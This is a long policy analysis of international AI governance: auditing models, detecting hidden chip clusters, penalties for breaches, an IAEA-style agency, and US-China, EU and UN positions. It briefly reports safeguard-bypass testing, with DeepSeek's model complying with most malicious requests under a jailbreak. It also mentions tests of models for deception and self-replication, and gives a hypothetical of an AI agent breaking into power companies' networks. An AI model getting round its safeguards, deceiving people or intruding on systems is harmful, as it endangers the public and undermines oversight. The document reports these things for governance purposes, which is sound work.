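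An audit agreement needs a way to check that customers use the same model the auditor tested. A protected area of the chip could compute a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and again when customers use it. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as medium, with a lead time of one to four years. Until then, the auditor can repeat a few tests through the public service and investigate if the answers differ.

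#### Satellites and electricity data

Satellites help find large data centres but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip with almost the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H200. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

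Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most businesses use less at night. But smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also have steady demand, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 chips.

A data centre at the existing American limit on rented computing, about 758 H100s, would draw less than one megawatt and look ordinary from above. DeepSeek's V3 training cluster would draw roughly two megawatts. To enforce such limits, governments therefore need sales records, customer checks and people on the ground.

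The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from one public project that trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above that size in its sample but missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state might manage to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Detection will probably get harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the first problem to become unmanageable, but they found that the eight proposals for international agreements they compared pay most attention to preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already know about.

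#### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies can work without permission and find things that nobody has declared. But a government may be unable to prove what it knows without revealing how it learned it. An unproven claim, like the American accusation against ASML in June, may justify a private warning, but it is a weak basis for a joint penalty.

Whistleblowers can report breaches of almost any promise, including falsified audits and hidden incidents. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation, cancel contract terms that prevent employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so investigators could interview a large share of them. But a small secret project has few people who might report it, and someone in an authoritarian state may doubt that a foreign government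 can protect their parents.

#### Combining weak methods

Several unreliable ways of detecting breaches can together deter cheating even if none would do so alone. Suppose that partners in the model have a chance q of discovering a breach each year, instead of discovering it after a fixed delay. With the same payoffs, the promise holds if q is at least (1 − d) / d, which is 25% when d is 0.8. One method with a 15% chance isn't enough, but two such methods are enough if they are independent, because their combined chance is about 28%.

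The methods must be independent of one another. An underground site with its own generators could escape both satellites and electricity records. An informant or a registry of chip sales would help more against such a site than a better satellite would.

### What could partners do about a breach?

States can respond in steps without going to court. A late reply or a missing chip may be an honest mistake, and permanent retaliation would destroy a useful agreement over it. A reasonable sequence would be:

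1. Ask for an explanation. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. Send a peer-review team to look at records, interview staff and repeat some checks.
3. Stop accepting reports from one auditor, or withdraw one company's chip licence.
4. Suspend recognition for a whole class of audits, or stop new licences for the country.
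5. Leave the agreement.

Each step should include clear conditions for reversing it. An auditor could regain recognition after passing a new inspection, and a data centre could get its licence back after accounting for every chip. A government is more likely to admit a problem if it knows what the penalty will be and when it will end.

The same model shows how long a suspension must last to deter a breach. Suppose the government again has a d of 0.8 and cooperation resumes after the suspension. If its partner notices the breach after one year, a two-year suspension is enough. The suspension must last four years if the partner takes two years to notice, and fourteen if it takes three. Few governments would believe a threat to suspend a valuable agreement for fourteen years, since the partner imposing the suspension would suffer too. Mild penalties are therefore realistic only if partners detect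 breaches quickly.

The right response to a breach also differs between agreements. Suspending recognition suits audit agreements because it protects the public as well as punishing the partner. A regulator that distrusts a foreign laboratory has good reason to do its own test. The safeguard clauses in trade agreements work in a similar way. For chip controls, withdrawing export licences is suitable because buyers need new chips every few years, though it has less effect on a country that already has all the chips it wants.

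Incident warnings are different because withholding them in retaliation would make both sides less safe. If Japan learned that the United States had hidden an incident, it could instead demand a joint review of the delay and publish the findings. It could also require American developers operating in Japan to report incidents directly to the Japanese government.

Without a court, each state decides for itself whether another has broken the agreement, and a government could invent a breach as an excuse to protect its own industry. Members could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons for any penalty and asking experts from uninvolved states for an opinion within 30 days. The opinion wouldn't bind anyone, but a government that ignored it would have more trouble persuading others to join the penalty.

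### Would a central authority do better?

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more ambitious than a medium-term agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

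An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change some limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Penalties would range from extra monitoring to sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project to build superintelligence, and the others would agree not to retaliate. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its covered chips.

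These rules address the weakest point of the compliance model. If one successful breach could give a state a permanent lead, threatening to end cooperation later won't deter it, and partners need the power to stop a breach in progress. But using that power on a mistaken report could start a war, and detection is far from adequate. The draft depends on finding clusters of 17 chips, while satellites become unreliable at spotting clusters of fewer than about 10,000. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, informants and domestic police to find the rest. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and propose reaching it in stages.

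Even this plan gives the central body limited independence. Scher and colleagues write that it "centralizes only those few functions which must be centralized". The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But in the convention's first 25 years no member asked for one, perhaps because each feared embarrassment if inspectors found nothing.

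#### An agency like the IAEA

Belfield and others have proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA employs its own inspectors and uses about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A state that wants to show it is keeping its promises can cite the findings of an inspector who doesn't work for its rival. A similar agency for AI could count chips and check registries, which would spare smaller states the cost of doing so themselves.

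But the IAEA still relies on states both to help detect violations and to punish them. Intelligence from member governments helped it discover undeclared nuclear activities in Iran and North Korea. When North Korea refused the special inspection it demanded in 1993, the agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons. An AI agency might discover breaches sooner, but its members would still have to decide whether to punish them.

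AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium is radioactive, while an AI chip looks much like other computer parts, and someone can copy a trained model onto a disk. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls threefold each year, unlike the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

#### What does history suggest about centralisation?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares centralised and dispersed systems in trade, climate, the environment and other fields, and finds good arguments for both.

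A central body can stop rules from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing gases that damage it with hydrofluorocarbons, which strongly warm the climate. Governments took decades to correct this. A similar conflict could arise over chips if one group of states promised developing countries more computing power while another group with many of the same members blocked the shipments.

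A single body is also easier for small states and civil society to take part in, since they can't send experts to a different meeting every week. Kenya's few AI evaluators could attend one technical committee more easily than six. Separate bodies would also compete for the same scarce specialists.

But large agreements take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% after eight months of talks. In the Uruguay Round, begun in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months, or about seven and a half years, to agree on a 38% cut. That is longer than the time from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2026. An AI treaty that took that long could set limits for models that nobody uses any more.

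If one central body handles everything, its failure damages every part of the system, and a company or powerful state needs to influence only that body. A bad institution may block a better one, because governments are reluctant to admit failure and start again. Cihon and colleagues therefore warn that a poorly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system.

Wide membership can also weaken rules. Negotiators removed most binding duties from the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval. An AI treaty open to every state might face the same pressure. A smaller group could adopt stricter rules, but developers who dislike those rules could then move to states outside the group.

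When authority is spread across several bodies, states can choose the forum that suits them, and Cihon and colleagues find that this can help or hurt. Campaigners who could not get a landmine ban in one forum negotiated it in another. But rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the objections of poorer ones. Developers who look for a lenient auditor pose a similar danger.

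The compliance model implies another trade-off. Combining audits, chips and incident warnings in one treaty discourages cheating, because a state that breaks its promise on chips could also lose recognition of its audits. But a dispute about one promise can then spread to the others. In the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, a dispute over electrical safety threatened the annex on telecoms. Separate agreements with a few agreed links between them seem safer. A falsified chip register could lead to extra audits, but it shouldn't cut off the emergency line.

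The research by Cihon and colleagues predates modern chatbots and draws its examples from fields that changed more slowly. Still, their preference for watching whether dispersed institutions fill the gaps or contradict each other seems sensible. NAAIMES has produced common testing advice without a central authority, though the advice took more than a year and a half and covers only the easier tests.

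### Which tasks need a common body?

A network of national institutions can handle most of the work on audits and incidents. The institutes can test models together, compare methods, review each other's laboratories and suspend recognition of bad results. National contact offices can exchange warnings directly, which is faster than sending them through a headquarters. Licensing offices can coordinate chip controls through matching national lists and a no-undercut rule. In each case, a state can see fairly well what its partners are providing and can respond if they stop.

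Some tasks seem to need a common body, or at least one office that acts for everyone:

- **Matching chip records.** If 500 chips leave Singapore's register and only 450 appear in Malaysia's, someone has to notice the difference. National registers could do this with shared identity numbers, but one office needs to compare them and follow up.
- **Keeping a single list of trusted auditors.** Without one, an auditor that loses recognition in Britain may keep working in Japan until somebody tells Tokyo. A small secretariat could publish the change the same day.
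- **Maintaining technical limits.** Thresholds for chips and models become outdated quickly. A technical panel could propose new numbers every six months, while each state decides whether to adopt them.
- **Checking facts between states that distrust each other.** Neither would accept the other's inspectors alone. They would need mixed teams or neutral ones, and a facility that both trust if they want to rerun tests on secret models.

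States can share the secretariat work at first. One country could host the auditor list while another runs the chip register, with copies kept in several capitals so that no host can alter or withhold the data. Members who trust each other could manage this way for several years. Neutral inspection is harder to improvise, because inspectors need legal rights of entry, protection from arrest and a budget that one unhappy government can't cancel.

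A common body with a few dozen staff and a narrow task would avoid many of the dangers Cihon and colleagues describe. It could publish discrepancies and request explanations, while states kept the power to impose penalties. Its mandate could expire after five years unless members renewed it, which would make the body easier to replace if it worked badly.

Taiwan would have to take part in any chip registry, and nuclear inspections offer a precedent for including it despite its disputed status. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could let a registry record chips as they leave TSMC's factories without requiring member states to recognise Taiwan.

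## Could the United States and China join the same agreement?

The United States and China could probably both join an agreement on incident warnings and some test methods. They are unlikely to accept each other's audits, because that requires trusting the auditors, and the two governments treat each other as rivals. They also won't enforce the same chip controls, because China is the main target of those controls. But an agreement without China would leave out the developers of about a third of notable AI models.

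### What China proposes

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls on governments to use the UN as "the main channel", respect national sovereignty, remove barriers to technology and help developing countries get computing power. It also supports risk testing and sharing information about AI threats.

China's AI plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". It lists these platforms with training courses and joint laboratories as help for developing countries, and doesn't explain whose results would count or who would check the testers. Laos could use one to accept a Chinese laboratory's results without China accepting any from an American one. A comparison of the two powers' AI plans at Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that China's came out through a conference in Shanghai, not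 directly from the government, and treats it mainly as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading. The wording on mutual recognition is therefore a starting point for talks but not yet an offer.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary mentions no tests, inspections or penalties. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

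*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) summarises a July meeting at which experts called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a set of commitments. They also said few African countries took part, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's count of ten. China appears to be the only founder that builds frontier models. If WAICO members recognised each other's tests, most of them would in practice be accepting China's.

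China objects to the groups that Washington leads. At the UN in July, its ambassador said countries had a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Eleven days later, President Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) places those remarks in the context of American chip controls and adds that Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes another Chinese plan from the same week, which includes better access to computing power.

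### What the United States accepts and refuses

The US government rejects global AI rules but is willing to make deals with individual countries, including China. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). That month the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

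In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He met Xi there the same day, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the meeting, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The two positions are compatible because the United States can end a bilateral arrangement at any time and no third country has a vote on it.

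Some Chinese commentators want much the same short list of topics. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, complains that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against a UN scientific panel on AI. It then proposes that the United States and China begin by notifying each other of major AI incidents and discussing how to evaluate frontier models. Two months later, the United States proposed an incident mechanism.

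The United States and China have also backed each other's texts when those texts imposed no obligations. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries. Both endorsed the voluntary declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026.

American test results may become harder to share. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified process to decide which frontier models the government should see early, and developers can voluntarily give it up to 30 days of access before release. Brookings reports that the lead agencies include the National Security Agency, while the standards institute that houses CAISI is only consulted. An intelligence agency will be reluctant to share its findings with allies, and even more reluctant to share them with China.

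### Where Britain and the EU stand

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and both countries signed its declaration. Britain has since aligned itself more closely with the United States. The two countries declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration in 2026. UK AISI depends on American companies for early access to their models. If it worked with Chinese testers, it would have to convince those companies that nothing confidential would reach the Chinese government.

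The EU joined Pax Silica but also supports the UN's work. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's statement to the UN meeting in July, welcomed the first dedicated gathering of all UN members on AI governance. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells a model in Europe, so Alibaba has the same duties as Google. The EU therefore doesn't need a treaty with China to ask for evidence about a Chinese model. A Chinese evaluator could supply some of that evidence if the Commission considered the evaluator qualified and independent, so the Commission may well be the first Western regulator to study a Chinese audit.

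Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether European rules change how developers work elsewhere. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for Europe. The other is that many measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, Chinese and American developers that sell in Europe will run similar tests even without an agreement between their governments.

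### Who tests AI models in China?

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. Several bodies share the work:

- The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities and research institutes and represents them abroad.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, studies AI risks and safety methods.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, both builds and tests models.
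- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks.
- The standards committee TC260 writes the documents that companies use for their compulsory security assessments.

A foreign institute therefore has to find out which of these bodies can speak for the government and which can share results, and it may need a different partner for each.

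China's compulsory assessments concentrate on forbidden content, but its researchers also test for the dangers that worry Western institutes. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of Chinese and Western models that covered seven risks, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed the laboratory's red lines, but for most of them it could not rule out that they had reached its lower warning level for biological and chemical risks. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

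As far as public records show, no Chinese body has published a joint test with a NAAIMES member. Most contact has been between individual researchers. Zeng sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit. In April 2025 Singapore brought Chinese and American researchers together to agree on research priorities. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 lists contributors from the British Standards Institution, two French safety organisations and several British universities, but none from a NAAIMES institute. The report proposes that countries coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", which is close to NAAIMES's aim.

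American officials already test Chinese models without asking permission. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI could run these tests because DeepSeek publishes its model files. Chinese testers can't examine leading American models as closely, because the companies keep the files secret and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. China would therefore gain more than the United States from an exchange of access. The gap could narrow if Chinese companies continue to become less open under commercial pressure, a trend that experts at the Brookings meeting noticed.

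### Do chip controls block cooperation or buy it?

Chip controls give China a political reason to refuse safety talks. If a country cannot buy the best chips because Washington considers its AI dangerous, its leaders may suspect that a safety proposal is another way to hold it back. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, argues that the United States and China both see governance almost entirely as part of their strategic competition, so they preserve their freedom to act instead of agreeing on common rules.

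The controls also make honest audits risky for Chinese companies. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou tells an auditor that it trained a model on 20,000 Nvidia chips. If American officials see the report and can find licences for only 8,000, they will look for the smugglers who supplied the other 12,000. The developer is safest saying nothing about its chips, but an auditor needs to know how much computing power went into a model. Governments could promise not to use safety reports for export enforcement, but American officials would find it hard to ignore evidence of a crime.

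Supporters of the controls can answer that China has little reason to accept inspections unless it gets something in return, and that it wants chips most. Washington could offer them in stages, for example by approving more H200 licences after each round of joint tests. A large American lead may also make it easier for American companies to be cautious, since a company two years ahead of its rivals may feel freer to spend three months on extra tests than one only two months ahead. But China's developers would then be under pressure to catch up and might skip tests of their own.

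So far the evidence doesn't fully support either side. The two governments agreed in September to set up an incident channel while the controls remained in place, so the controls haven't prevented modest cooperation. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, 2026). Washington has used chips to bargain for revenue and rare earths, but no published deal exchanges them for a safety commitment. Chips may give the United States leverage on safety, but nobody has tried to use it for this purpose, and it will weaken as Huawei's chips improve.

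### Three ways to divide the membership

| Design | What members could exchange safely | What would probably break it |
|---|---|---|
| One agreement for all states | Public test methods, brief incident notices, training for regulators | American refusal of global rules, a dispute over chip controls, or China's objection to Taiwan |
| An allied agreement, with a separate US-China arrangement | Confidential test records and chip data among allies; incident notices between Washington and Beijing | A US-China bargain that ignores the allies, or a crisis that ends talks between the two powers |
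| Layers with different members | Chip data among suppliers; test methods and results on open models with any willing state; incident notices with everyone | Use of safety information to enforce chip controls, or pressure on other states to pick a side |

#### One agreement for all

A single agreement would suit incident warnings but little else. China would not agree to enforce chip export controls against itself, and the United States would not drop those controls to sign. A chip registry would also be of little use without Taiwan's TSMC, but Beijing opposes Taiwan's membership of bodies for states. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Any agreed text would probably contain only what the most reluctant member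 could accept.

#### Allies, plus a US-China arrangement

Allies can share much more than the United States and China can, since they already exchange secrets in other fields. British and American testers could compare test questions about dangerous biology that neither would show to China. The United States and China would warn each other about incidents through a separate channel, without having to agree on audits or chip export controls.

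Countries outside the channel might not receive the warnings. Suppose China tells the United States that a Chinese AI agent has entered the networks of power companies in Japan and Kenya. If the notice is confidential, American officials may have to ask China before they warn the other two countries. The arrangement would need a clause letting either side immediately share the facts a third country needs to protect itself.

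This design would also entrench the world's division into two groups. A Brazilian bank that wanted to use one Chinese and one American model might have to compare certificates based on different tests. Experts at the Brookings meeting thought the United States and China could also split over standards for AI agents, on which NAAIMES has little common guidance so far.

#### Layers

A layered arrangement looks the most workable, because each promise would bind only the states needed to keep it. The states that supply chips would coordinate export controls among themselves. Any competent institute could join the work on test methods, and any state could name a contact office for incidents. NAAIMES already publishes its guidance, so testers in Beijing can follow it without becoming members.

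The first joint test could be deliberately uncontroversial. Testers at institutes in Beijing, London and Singapore could agree on the settings, then separately run a year-old open model on the same forty published hacking exercises. If the model solved 30% of them in Beijing and 45% in London, the testers would compare their records and look for the cause. Nobody would reveal a secret, since everyone would already have the model and the exercises. After two or three such tests, each institute would know how carefully the others worked.

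It would be unsafe to share much more than this. States should withhold dangerous biological questions and any trick that still defeats the safeguards of a model in use. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities, is a harder case because a prompt or tool that works well in a test can also make the model a better hacker. If the institutes share only ordinary methods, their scores will be comparable but will understate what models can do, so each government would still need its own secret tests to learn how dangerous a model is.

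Incident notices also have to stay separate from chip controls. A notice could describe what an agent did without saying how many chips trained it or where they came from. China might still threaten to stop sending notices whenever the United States tightened a chip control, and the United States might make notices a condition for export licences. Such threats may not be very attractive, since each side would lose early warnings if the notices stopped, but leaders under pressure don't always consider that loss.

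### The states in between

Many governments want technology from both powers and would rather not choose.

| State | What it hosts | What it wants | Its leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Growing data centres, including a planned $15 billion Google hub | Affordable computing, models in its own languages | A market of more than 1.4 billion people |
| Gulf states | Very large data centres, many still planned | A steady supply of Nvidia chips, a role as an AI exporter | Cheap energy and money to invest |
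| Singapore | An experienced AI testing institute, a busy chip trade | Open trade with both sides | Skilled testers, records of chip shipments |
| Malaysia | Data centres that serve many Chinese customers, chip packaging | Investment from both sides | Power to inspect sites that Washington can't enter |
| Brazil | Data centres on a mostly renewable grid | Local computing power, its own AI law | A large market, the second-largest known rare-earth reserves |
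| Kenya | A small AI institute in NAAIMES | Computing power, training, better tests in Kiswahili | Little alone, more as part of an African group at the UN |

Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO in July and were among the five countries whose chip imports needed a new American licence in November. There is no public evidence that BIS was punishing them for joining, but other governments may notice the overlap.

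Countries and companies that side with the United States or China may have to give something up. The Emirati company G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei chips, and her office soon withdrew the statement.

States between the US and China have some bargaining power because they can buy from either. The Brookings experts reported that some firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were expensive or hard to get. They also said that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The possibility that partners will switch to Chinese models gives Washington a reason to treat them well. But the option of buying from China doesn't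 help a country that needs tens of thousands of the best chips, since China can't yet supply them.

Laws offer less leverage for now. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and that Brazil was legislating ahead of several G7 countries. But only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on their own findings.

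These states could do more together as customers. If India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore agreed that their ministries would buy only models audited by one published method, Alibaba and OpenAI would both have a reason to use that method. The United States and China wouldn't have to sign anything. The buyers would have to accept some delay, though, and a government that urgently wanted a cheap model might be the first to make an exception.

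### What the UN can add

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the one forum where all these states have a seat. The General Assembly set it up by consensus, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. Governments use the Dialogue to compare experience, but it cannot make rules.

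At the meeting, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Japan, a US partner, didn't mention them in its statement either, so the split didn't follow the line between US and Chinese partners. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

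That makes the Dialogue a better place to recruit members for an agreement than to write one. A safety scheme that offers Kenya computing time and training for its testers will attract more support at the Dialogue than one that only collects reports. China understands this and offers training. Washington mostly offers its partners a place in its supply chain, which matters less to countries that have no part in making chips.

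China is open to international oversight of AI within the UN, but the United States is not, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Dialogue could still help with tasks that both powers tolerate. It could publish a one-page form for incident notices and a list of national contact offices, for any state to use if it wished. One expert at the Brookings meeting said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new ones. There isn't much time to try this, because the Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027 and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a later session.
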